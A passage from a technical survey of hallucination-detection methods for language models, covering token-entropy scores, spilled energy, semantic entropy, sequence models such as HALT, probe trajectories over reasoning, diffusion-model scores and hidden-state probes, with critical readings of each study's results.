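If the mean entropy is higher than 60% of the reference values and the maximum is higher than 98%, the score is $\sqrt{0.60 \times 0.98} = 0.77$. The score's median AUROC across the 80 combinations was 0.653, compared with 0.652 for perplexity.

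The small gain follows from the formula. $F_0$ never decreases, so applying it to the mean entropy doesn't change the ranking of responses, apart from ties, and the same is true of the maximum. The reference only affects how the mean and maximum are weighed against each other. Consistent with this, the AUROC stayed at 0.653 when Villani and colleagues replaced half of the reference tokens with hallucinated ones. The score therefore needs no labels, which is convenient, but it is hard to call it a comparison with non-hallucinated text when half of the reference can be hallucinated. The same insensitivity suggests that reusing all 500 responses per experiment for both calibration and testing did little harm.

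Their comparison also can't show whether perplexity or mean entropy works better. The two measures have the same AUROC to three decimal places on all eight datasets, both for Llama 3 8B and for GPT-4o-mini. Perplexity uses the probabilities of the chosen tokens, while mean entropy uses whole distributions, so such close agreement suggests the code calculated the same quantity twice.

The method also comes with a proof that its error rates fall exponentially with response length, provided that token entropies are independent and hallucination raises both their mean and their maximum. The bound on false alarms is $\exp(-2n\delta^2/(\ln d)^2)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, $d$ is the vocabulary size and $\delta$ is how far the threshold lies above the mean for faithful responses. With 128,000 vocabulary entries and a $\delta$ of 0.5 nats, the bound drops below 5% at about 830 tokens. Computing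 entropies from only the top 20 tokens narrows their range, which reduces this to about 54 tokens. The experiments capped responses at 128 or 256 tokens, and Villani and colleagues report that the score weakens for responses shorter than ten tokens.

### Mismatches between consecutive steps

All of these methods start from probabilities. Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, go back one stage, to the logits that go into softmax. Suppose that the exponential of a token's logit were an unnormalised probability for the whole text up to that token. Then the value for a text should equal the total for all of its one-token extensions, because every longer text passes through exactly one of them. The model calculates the first quantity when it chooses token $v_t$ and the second one step later. Spilled energy is the difference, on a log scale:

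$$\Delta E_t = \ln \sum_k e^{z_{t+1,k}} - z_{t,v_t}$$

Here $z_{t,k}$ is the logit of token $k$ at position $t$. The paper's definition gives the difference with both signs. If the chosen token has a logit of 12 and the next step's total is 15 on the log scale, 3 units have "spilled". The method needs no training, and the hypothesis is that errors come with larger spills.

Ordinary training on next-token probabilities doesn't force the two quantities to match, because adding 5 to every logit at one step changes the spill by 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The case for spilled energy therefore has to rest on its results. It also can't be calculated from API logprobs alone, because softmax has already removed the overall level of the logits.

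Minut and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on nine benchmarks. The average AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.77, depending on the model, compared with 0.50 to 0.63 for the logit of the answer token. Scores varied widely between benchmarks. For base Llama, the score was 0.43 on sentiment in film reviews, which is worse than guessing, and 0.9997 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The MNLI score is more likely due to some difference in format between right and wrong answers than to the difficulty of the judgements. For the instruction-tuned Llama, Orgad and colleagues' probes did better on five of the nine benchmarks when each probe was trained and tested on the same benchmark.

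The method also depends on finding the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Rome" in a sentence about Italy's capital. Minut and colleagues find them by prompting the model for a brief answer. Scoring only those tokens raised the average AUROC to 0.73, which they report as a 24% gain, so the average for whole responses was at most 0.59. Punctuation and the first words of sentences cause false alarms, again because many continuations are acceptable there.

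### Semantic entropy

The usual comparator for these methods tackles the wording problem directly, at the price of generating more answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and group them by meaning. Two answers share a group if each entails the other, given the question, according to a second language model. The method then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group $C_i$, rescales the totals to sum to 1 and takes the entropy over groups:

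$$\text{SE} = -\sum_i P(C_i) \ln P(C_i)$$

A long answer has a very low total probability regardless of its content, so each answer is scored by the mean logprob of its tokens instead of the sum. A discrete version uses the share of answers in each group instead of token probabilities. It performed about as well and requires only the text of the answers.

In the worked example, ten samples of the correct answer might be worded in ten different ways. Treating each wording as a separate outcome gives an entropy of $\ln 10 = 2.30$, but they all mean the same thing, so the semantic entropy is 0. If ten samples of the guessed year include each of the five candidates twice, the semantic entropy is $\ln 5 = 1.61$. The guess now correctly scores as more uncertain than the correct answer. The misconception still scores 0 because the model repeats it in every sample.

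Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wordings. But grouping answers by meaning can produce errors. For a question about when BSkyB launched its digital service, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and caused a false alarm. Ten samples can also be too few. If a model gives a rival answer 10% of the time, that answer will be missing from all ten samples in 35% of cases.

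The extra computation consists of generating ten more answers and grouping them. The second model compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions, so it makes 18 entailment judgements if all ten answers agree and 90 if no two agree. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids most of this computation by training a probe to predict the semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single pass.

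Whether semantic entropy is worth the extra computation seems to depend on the setting. In tests by Villani and colleagues, the perplexity baseline beat semantic entropy on all eight datasets for GPT-4o-mini and on five of eight for Llama 3 8B. They used a different entailment model and put five example answers in each prompt. The examples may have standardised the wording of the models' answers, leaving less of the noise that semantic entropy is meant to remove.

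Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed, and say that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, attribute some of semantic entropy's failures to its use of probabilities after softmax. They keep the grouping by meaning but calculate the uncertainty from logits, and report better detection on several benchmarks. That could help when all the samples agree and the entropy over groups is zero. But if the model has learned a false claim as firmly as a true one, its output may show no uncertainty in either the logits or the probabilities.

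## Using the order of the tokens

Suppose one response has token entropies of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 nats, and another has the same values in reverse. Both have a mean of 1.25 and a maximum of 2.0, and any other average or extreme is also the same for both. Yet the model became more certain as it wrote the first response and less certain as it wrote the second. A generation-order statistic can distinguish the two because it depends on the position of each value in the response.

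Grünefeld and colleagues use five such statistics. Three are the average uncertainty over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter of the response. The other two come from fitting a straight line to the whole series. One is its slope:

$$m = \frac{\sum_t (t - \bar t)(H_t - \bar H)}{\sum_t (t - \bar t)^2}$$

The other is $r^2$, the share of the variation that the line accounts for. It is 1 if the values lie exactly on a sloping line and 0 if the line fits no better than a constant. Researchers also use the change from one token to the next and the number of spikes. The table adds a third ordering of the same four values.

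| Statistic | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | 1.0, 2.0, 0.5, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Early mean | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Middle mean | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Late mean | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Slope per token | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| $r^2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean size of change between steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.17 |
| Tokens above 1.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jumps of more than 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

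Counting tokens above a fixed level gives the same result in any order, so a spike count uses order only if it compares each token with its neighbours. The average signed change between steps is just the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps, because the intermediate values cancel. The slope also depends on length. A steady fall from 1.0 to 0.2 nats gives a slope of about −0.008 nats per token over 100 tokens but −0.002 over 400.

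### HALT: a network that processes the whole series

Instead of choosing statistics by hand, a researcher can train a neural network on the full series. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, start with 20 logprobs per token, one for the chosen token and 19 for the likeliest alternatives. They add five features:

- the average of the 20 logprobs
- the chosen token's rank
- the entropy of the 20 probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1
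- the entropy of the alternatives alone
- the change since the previous token in $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chosen token's rescaled probability

Only the last feature compares neighbouring tokens. HALT otherwise captures token order with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that processes a sequence one item at a time while updating a running vector. Learned gates control how much of the old vector each update keeps. HALT has five layers of these units running both forwards and backwards, so its output at each token reflects what comes before and after. It averages the outputs at the 15% of positions where they are largest and turns the result into a probability of hallucination. The network has about 5 million parameters. It needs a complete response because it also processes the tokens backwards.

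The benchmark, HUB, regroups four existing datasets into ten clusters by task. Its broad definition of hallucination includes faulty reasoning, such as a wrong sum. Training used about 60,000 responses from four clusters: chat, data-to-text, summarisation and question answering. The 8,114 test responses also cover six clusters absent from training, one for world knowledge and five for kinds of reasoning. Shapiro and colleagues used examples from those six clusters to choose settings and the decision threshold. These examples came from different source datasets than the test examples. All the HUB results are for replayed text from many sources. Unless another model is named, the logprobs in the results below come from Llama 3.1 8B.

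The main score is macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for hallucinated and accurate responses. On this test set, guessing labels at random in proportion to their frequency scores 0.507, and always guessing the same label scores 0.327.

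| Detector | Input | Overall macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | Summary statistics | 0.418 |
| Logistic regression | Summary statistics | 0.430 |
| Recurrent network without gates, both directions | Full series | 0.551 |
| Convolutional network | Full series | 0.565 |
| GRU, forwards only | Full series | 0.600 |
| Transformer | Full series | 0.618 |
| HALT (GRU, both directions) | Full series | 0.670 |

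Shapiro and colleagues attribute the gap of 12 to 24 points between the two groups to temporal structure. But both order-free models score below random guessing, which suggests a problem with their decision thresholds and not just a lack of information. On the RAGTruth part of the data, for which the paper gives both measures, HALT's macro-F1 was 0.657, compared with 0.372 for the average entropy of the alternatives. Their AUROCs, which unlike F1 don't depend on the threshold, were much closer, at 0.707 and 0.663.

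The two groups also differ in capacity and in the detail they receive. The order-free models get summaries of each response, while HALT gets 25 numbers for every token and has millions of weights to combine them. HALT could learn a rule that ignores order but uses information missing from the summaries, such as how many tokens have an unusual combination of rank and entropy.

The ablations narrow this down only slightly, because none of them removes the order while keeping the network fixed. The network scored 0.616 with the 20 logprobs alone and 0.638 with the five features alone. Adding the step-change feature after the others raised the score from 0.660 to 0.670. A version limited to one logprob per token still reached 0.593, so most of the network's advantage over the order-free models doesn't require detail about the alternative tokens.

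Response length alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT, so the network isn't mainly measuring length. This comparison doesn't test whether token order matters, either.

HALT's performance also varies by task. On code, averaging the entropy of the alternatives gave a macro-F1 of 0.667, compared with HALT's 0.477. When Llama 3.1 8B generated its own answers, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, but between 0.59 and 0.66 on four others. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's PARALLAX experiments also gave conflicting results on the value of logprobs. Each version of HALT is specific to one language model. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the Llama version to logprobs from Qwen 2.5 7B, its macro-F1 fell to 0.540. Training a new version takes 10 to 25 minutes on one GPU.

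### Shuffling the tokens

The direct way to isolate the effect of token order is to shuffle the tokens, retrain the same network and measure how much accuracy it loses. Shapiro and colleagues don't report this test. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, ran it on the related task of marking which words in a response are hallucinated.

Itkin's detector uses 33 features per word. Twenty come from the text, such as whether the word appears in the source document. Seven come from a model that judges whether the source supports or contradicts each sentence, and six come from TinyLlama, a small, separate language model run on the finished response. The table shows word-level AUROCs on RAGTruth, averaged over ten training runs.

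| Detector | What it adds | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on each word | – | 0.730 |
| Neural network on each word | Capacity | 0.765 |
| GRU on shuffled words | Access to the other words | 0.791 |
| GRU on words in order | Order | 0.840 |

Order therefore accounts for 4.9 of the 11 points between the simplest detector and the best one. If we compared only the first and last rows, which is roughly what HALT's main ablation does, we would attribute all 11 to order. The 4.9 may be an underestimate, because the shuffled words kept their original features, including their position in the response and running averages over earlier words. The network could still use these features to recover some of the original order.

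However, the result is hard to apply to HALT. Hallucinated words come in runs. In RAGTruth, a word is hallucinated 90% of the time when the previous word is hallucinated, but only 0.6% of the time when the previous word is accurate. Knowing which words are neighbours therefore helps a lot in labelling each word, but this advantage doesn't carry over directly to labelling a whole response. Token probabilities also contributed little to Itkin's detector. In a single training run, its AUROC was 0.832 with the text features alone and 0.845 with all 33 features. Neither study measured how much the order of the logprobs adds to a judgement about a whole response.

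### Uncertainty trace profiles

Grünefeld and colleagues applied their five statistics to reasoning that models generate live. They tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles. They labeled each piece of reasoning by whether its final answer was right.

They record three measures of uncertainty at each token. The first is entropy. The second is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chosen token's probability, and it is highest when $p$ is 0.5. The third is the squared size of the gradient of $p$ with respect to all the model's weights, which estimates how much the probability would change if training had produced slightly different weights. They calculate each measure for both the next token and the model's eventual final answer. Five statistics for each of the six resulting series give 30 features. A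 live monitor could use only the next-token series, since the final answer doesn't exist yet. It would also need the model's weights to calculate the gradient.

The table gives the AUROC of a logistic regression under five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. In the "entropy" columns, the regression uses only the five statistics for next-token entropy.

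| Model | GSM8K, all 30 | GSM8K, entropy | ProntoQA, all 30 | ProntoQA, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.717 | 0.799 | 0.811 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.684 | 0.550 | 0.532 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.788 | 0.519 | 0.544 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.664 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.657 | 0.600 |

The profiles work moderately well for every model on GSM8K, but they are close to chance for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 on ProntoQA. These small models may be guessing on ProntoQA's logic puzzles, in which case right and wrong answers would follow similar reasoning, but the experiment doesn't test this.

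The best AUROC on GSM8K was 0.801 with only the first 300 tokens, almost the same as with full responses. This could let a system abandon a bad attempt early, but how early depends on the length of the response. A solution to a school mathematics problem may be only a few hundred tokens long, while a reasoning model can write thousands.

As with HALT, it isn't clear how much of the performance comes from order. The main comparison is with Self-Certainty, which averages how far each token's distribution is from uniform. Self-Certainty scored between 0.491 and 0.728 on GSM8K, and it matched the full profile for Qwen 3. But it measures a different quantity, so the two methods differ in more than their use of order. The three window means also determine the overall mean, which is a quarter of the early mean plus half of the middle mean plus a quarter of the late mean, so they carry information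 that doesn't depend on order. A fairer control would use the overall means of the same six series.

The paper is inconsistent about how uncertainty falls in correct and incorrect responses. According to the abstract, uncertainty falls more steeply and less linearly in correct responses, but the discussion links a steeper and more linear slope to incorrect ones. The detailed comparison supports the abstract on steepness, since uncertainty usually falls less over an incorrect response. Linearity depends on the model. The decline was more linear in correct responses for Llama 3.1 and in incorrect responses for the models trained to reason at length, so a rule based on $r^2$ would need a different sign for different models.

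### Where a hallucination begins

A slope describes the whole response, but a hallucination may last only a few words. The median hallucinated span in RAGTruth is five words long. Itkin lined up 1,136 spans by their first word and found that TinyLlama's entropy rose from 1.18 to 1.66 nats at the onset, while overlap with the source document fell. Itkin also cites Snel and Oh (2025), who found on the same benchmark that entropy detects the first token of a span with an AUROC of nearly 0.8 but detects later tokens hardly better than chance. This makes sense because the first token of an invented name may be a choice among many, but the rest is then easy to predict.

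Some of this rise may have nothing to do with hallucination. Invented details are often names and numbers, and the first token of a correct name or number can also be hard to predict. The right comparison would be with the start of accurate details of the same kind.

Differences in style between models are another complication. Itkin compared hallucinated and accurate responses to the same query. When different models had written the two responses, TinyLlama's entropy was 0.295 higher for the hallucinated one. When the same model had written both, the difference was only 0.090, about 70% smaller, based on 69 queries. A detector trained on text from several models could therefore learn to recognise the style of the model that hallucinates more often. Style differences between models don't explain the jump at the onset, which was measured by comparing words within a single response.

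In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that a single "forking token" can determine the outcome. At each position in a response from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, they substituted each likely alternative token, had the model complete the response many times, and recorded the final answers. For one question about an actor, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common until token 34. After that token, nearly all completions ended in the same wrong answer. Some forks occurred at spaces and punctuation marks. If the model is already committed to an answer after a fork, low uncertainty near the end is weak evidence that the answer is right. Finding a fork takes a lot of resampling, because the alternatives at a high-entropy token may differ only in wording.

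### Following a judgement as the text unfolds

Token entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, but monitoring a response requires a running estimate of how it will turn out. One way to get this estimate is to apply a probe to the hidden states at every token and record its outputs as a series. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) calls this series a probe trajectory and tests it on seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The probe uses the hidden states from the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the final response will be harmful or, in separate experiments, whether a mathematical answer will be wrong.

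The results depend heavily on how the probe combines tokens. In the harmfulness experiments, a probe that used only the latest token had a mean AUROC of 0.720. Averaging over all tokens so far gave 0.913, and taking the maximum gave 0.925. The single-token probe was worse than both in all 28 combinations of model and training data. Its output also changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, so an alarm based on it would keep switching on and off.

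A hidden state largely reflects the text around its own position, and evidence of harm may be strong at one token and absent at the next. Pooling preserves that evidence. In the maximum version, the probe first converts the hidden state at token $i$ into a new vector $z_i$, then keeps the largest value so far in each entry:

$$\tilde z_t = \max_{1 \le i \le t} z_i$$

Each entry can only rise, but the predicted probability can still fall because the classifier may give some entries negative weights. With averaging, each new token has less weight as the response grows, and token 1,000 contributes a thousandth of the average. Both methods produce smooth trajectories by construction, so their smoothness isn't evidence that the model's internal state changes smoothly.

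The maximum at the end of the reasoning doesn't depend on the order of the vectors. Chrabąszcz and colleagues therefore compared this final reading with a second classifier that uses features of the trajectory, such as its trend, volatility and last value. The final reading had an AUROC below 0.70 in 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In those cases, the trajectory features added an average of 21.7 points, but they added little where the probe already worked well.

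Some of this gain may come from retraining. On Aegis, a safety dataset, the final reading for Gemma 4 12B had an AUROC of 0.307. A second classifier trained on Aegis reached 0.933, but it could have learned to reverse the score, which would give 0.693 without any information about order. A version trained only on a different dataset, where the original score ranked examples in the right direction, still reached 0.802, which is better evidence that the trajectory contains additional information.

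In mathematics, the trajectory classifier came close to its best performance after 5% of the reasoning. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take this to mean that instability appears almost immediately. The classifier could also be estimating the problem's difficulty, because a model that has written 5% of its reasoning may not have made its mistake yet. Harmfulness predictions improved gradually during the reasoning, which fits better with evidence accumulating in the text.

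*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether the current step introduces an error from whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong, which can be hard to tell apart in a single trajectory. After a mistake, a model may take many valid steps from a false premise, or it may correct itself and get back on track.

The method treats each sentence as a step and averages its hidden states, with weights that rise from the first token to the last, which counts about 2.7 times as much. One probe uses this average to score the step. A second probe uses the average and the step score to judge the prefix, meaning everything up to that point. The data covers more than 200,000 steps from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claude 4.5 supplied the labels, and people checked a sample.

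| AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current step | 0.878 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| Prefix, over all steps | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| Prefix, at the final step only | 0.727 | 0.811 | 0.922 |

The second row probably makes the method look better than it is for Llama and Qwen. Early prefixes are less likely to contain an error than late ones, so a probe can score well over all steps partly by detecting how far the reasoning has progressed. Detecting progress doesn't help at the final step, where every response is complete. The final-step figure is also more useful for deciding whether to trust an answer.

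In the example trajectories, the prefix score rises quickly after an error but falls only after several corrective steps. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a property of hallucination in long reasoning. Their training method encourages the same pattern, though. If $c^{\text{step}}$ is the step score and $c^{\text{prefix}}$ the prefix score, one term in the training loss adds this penalty at each step:

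$$\big[\max(0,\; c^{\text{step}} - c^{\text{prefix}})\big]^2 \,\big(c^{\text{step}}\big)^2$$

If the step score is 0.9 and the prefix score is 0.3, the penalty is 0.29, but if the scores are swapped, it is zero. This term pushes the prefix score up after an alarm but never pulls it down after a correction. The main loss trains the prefix score to follow the labels in both directions, so slow recovery isn't inevitable. But we can't tell from the examples how much of the slow recovery comes from the language model.

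### Text that doesn't appear from left to right

In all of these studies, the models generate tokens in the order they appear in the text. Diffusion language models instead start with a fixed number of masked positions. At each step, they calculate probabilities for the whole sequence and reveal tokens at some of those positions, so the last word of an answer can appear before the first. Every position has an entropy at every step, so building a detector requires choosing which values to use and when to use them.

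Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, use the entropy of each token at the step that reveals it. Their score gives more weight to later steps and needs no training:

$$\text{TRE} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{t}{T} \sum_{i \in R_t} H_t(i)$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $R_t$ is the set of positions that the model reveals at step $t$. If a model reveals one token per step with entropies of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, the score is 2.5. In the reverse order, it is 3.75. The formula adds entropies instead of averaging them, so longer answers tend to score higher.

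Weng and colleagues tested two diffusion models on three question-answering benchmarks, with 64 and 128 steps. Their mean AUROC was 0.827 for LLaDA 8B and 0.811 for Dream 7B, compared with 0.720 and 0.808 for TraceDet, a trained detector for diffusion models.

The gains come mainly from measuring entropy when the model commits to a token, rather than from weighting later steps more heavily. For LLaDA with 128 steps, weighting all steps equally lowered the AUROC from 0.822 to 0.811 on TriviaQA and from 0.856 to 0.851 on HotpotQA, and made no difference on CommonsenseQA. Using the entropy of all positions, revealed or not, lowered it to 0.640, 0.709 and 0.757 on the three datasets, respectively.

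## Training a probe on hidden states

The probe trajectories above are only as good as the probe that produces each reading. Training one takes labelled responses, access to the model's weights and little computation beyond running the model. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, followed a typical procedure with three open models that answered numerical questions about company filings:

1. Have the model answer each question, and label each answer right or wrong.
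2. Run the model over the prompt and its own answer, and save the hidden state at every answer token.
3. Keep one layer. Wang fixed this in advance at two-thirds of the model's depth.
4. Average the saved vectors over the answer's tokens, which leaves one vector $h$ per answer.
5. Rescale each entry using its mean and spread in the training data, then fit a logistic regression.
6. For a new answer, calculate $h$ in the same way and read off the probability.

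The logistic regression is the simple probe from earlier with a constant $b$ added:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

If $y_i$ is 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for an accurate one, fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum is large when the probe gives high probabilities to the wrong labels. The last term keeps the weights small. This matters because, with 4,096 weights and 4,000 training examples, some choice of weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

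### The score as a position along a direction

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries. Accurate answers are centred on (1, 1) and hallucinated ones on (3, 2). In both groups, the entries are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. If the groups are the same size, the best probe has $w = (0.5, 4)$ and $b = -7$.

The score $w^\top h + b$ measures how far a state $h$ lies along the direction of $w$. The states (2, 2) and (6, 1.5) are far apart, but the step from one to the other is at right angles to $w$, so both score 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. States that score 0, such as (2, 1.5), lie on the boundary, where the probability is 0.5.

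The arrow $w$ points in a different direction from the mean difference, (2, 1), which runs from one centre to the other. Ranking states along the mean difference gives an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for $w$. The centres are further apart in the first entry, but that entry also varies more within each group, so the best probe relies mostly on the second. In general, for bell-shaped groups with the same covariance $\Sigma$ and mean difference $\Delta\mu$, the best direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$.

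The gap can be just as large in real models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two kinds of direction in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, first on true and false answers and then on positive and negative reviews. Directions adjusted for the spread within each group had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference.

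### SAPLMA and its record since 2023

Much of this work follows Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). The original was a nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Azaria and Mitchell always tested it on a topic absent from training, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about that topic.

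When they shuffled the labels, the network reached only 62.5% accuracy on its own training data, compared with 86.4% for the real labels. They conclude that it lacks the capacity to memorise the training set completely. But the network has over a million weights for about 5,000 sentences, so training for only five passes through the data probably limited memorisation more than capacity did.

SAPLMA still performs better than many later methods. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran it as a logistic regression on the last token and chose the layer by cross-validation. Across 12 models, its mean AUROC was 0.879 on HaluBench, a question-answering benchmark, and 0.706 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their own, more elaborate probe averaged 0.879 and 0.669. On HaluBench with Llama-3.3-70B, SAPLMA scored 0.91, while the five detectors they call label-free scored between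 0.31 and 0.67.

These scores should be compared with a high baseline, though, because a control that used only the wording of the answers reached 0.77 on HaluBench and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. On RAGTruth, SAPLMA scored 0.46, no better than guessing. This doesn't prove that hidden states carry no signal on RAGTruth, because the experiment used only 400 responses for training and 100 for testing, and Rathmayr and colleagues got 0.88 or more on the same benchmark.

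### Which layer and which tokens

Early layers mostly represent individual words, and the last layers are specialised for predicting the next token, so researchers usually probe the layers in between. In Azaria and Mitchell's tests on Llama 2 7B, accuracy was 83% at the middle layer and 71% at the last. Wang's AUROC rose from 0.67–0.70 at the input to 0.76–0.79 at about two-thirds of the depth and then levelled off. Sadeghi and Becker used a layer at 44% of the depth, and on average it came within 0.004 of the best of ten depths in every model. The exact layer seems to matter little as long as it isn't near the input. Choosing the layer in advance lowered Wang's AUROC by at most 0.013, and it keeps researchers from picking one that happens to suit the test set.

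The choice of token matters more. Probes commonly use the last token because attention gives it access to everything before it. Orgad and colleagues instead used the exact answer tokens, which they define as the tokens that, if modified, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". The table gives AUROCs for linear probes at three positions, with the best layer for each position chosen on separate validation data.

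| Model and dataset | End of question | Last token of response | Last exact answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, Math | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, Math | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Orgad and colleagues needed an extra step to find these tokens, prompting a language model to extract the answer. The method also assumes that a response has one short answer. Token position may matter less for other questions about hidden states. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) studied 12 models and found consistent trends at the last token of the response, the token before the exact answer and the last token of the exact answer.

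For longer text, probes usually pool over tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes mean pooling as scoring each token and averaging the scores. For a linear probe, this is the same as scoring the average hidden state, if the averaging comes before $\sigma$. The paper also describes attention pooling, in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token. Rathmayr and colleagues found that mean pooling beat any single position in all 28 combinations of layer and model they tried, usually by about 0.1 over the second-to-last token.

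Maximum pooling can combine entries from different tokens into a vector that no single token had. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* found that maximum pooling did worse than mean pooling in nine of twelve settings when applied to raw hidden states. It did better in all twelve when a small network first converted each token's hidden state into learned features. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.3-70B, adding this network raised maximum pooling's AUROC from 0.880 to 0.937, while mean pooling stayed at about 0.91.

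Outside that setting, nonlinear probes seem to add little. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) compared linear probes with two-layer networks on ten models and found them equivalent to within 0.03 on a correlation scale. Tuning the networks' settings produced gains of 0.01 to 0.07.

### Detecting invented names, dates and citations

All of these probes give one score to a whole answer, but a long response can contain dozens of correct details and a few invented ones. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains probes to score every token. It targets entities, such as names, dates and citations, because they have clear boundaries in the text and can often be verified with a search engine.

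The training data came from responses to over 20,000 prompts that call for detailed answers, including biographies, legal cases and requests for references. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in the responses and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The last two labels both counted as hallucinated, so an obscure but real detail can be mislabelled. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. A second check used paraphrased Wikipedia passages with 904 inserted errors. The labelling process caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

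The probe is a logistic regression at 95% of the model's depth. Its training had to allow for entities that are only partly wrong. In "born in 2002", for instance, the error may lie entirely in "02", and training the probe to flag "born" would be a mistake. The loss therefore has two parts:

$$(1-\omega)\sum_i a_i\, L(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_s L\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

Here $L$ is the logistic loss for one prediction, $i$ runs over tokens and $s$ over entities. The weight $a_i$ is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. The second part requires only one token in a hallucinated entity to score high, but every token in a supported entity to score low. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from all the tokens and then concentrates on the most informative ones. In testing, an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

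A second version also trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small additions to the language model's layers. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the five models in the study.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
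| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The main result, an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.71 for semantic entropy, is for the LoRA probe. The plain linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, achieves most of that improvement. Adapters can change what the model writes, but on Llama 3.1 8B, penalizing changes to the output probabilities nearly eliminated this effect, and the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.89.

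The long-form results are the most convincing, especially those on HealthBench, which played no part in training. The TriviaQA and MATH results are easier to question. The TriviaQA set includes only questions the model got right five times out of five or not at all, which removes the borderline cases. On MATH, a solution's score is the maximum over all its tokens, so longer solutions have more chances to score high, and harder problems probably have longer solutions. The probes' advantage was also less consistent on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where token entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA (0.94 against 0.92).

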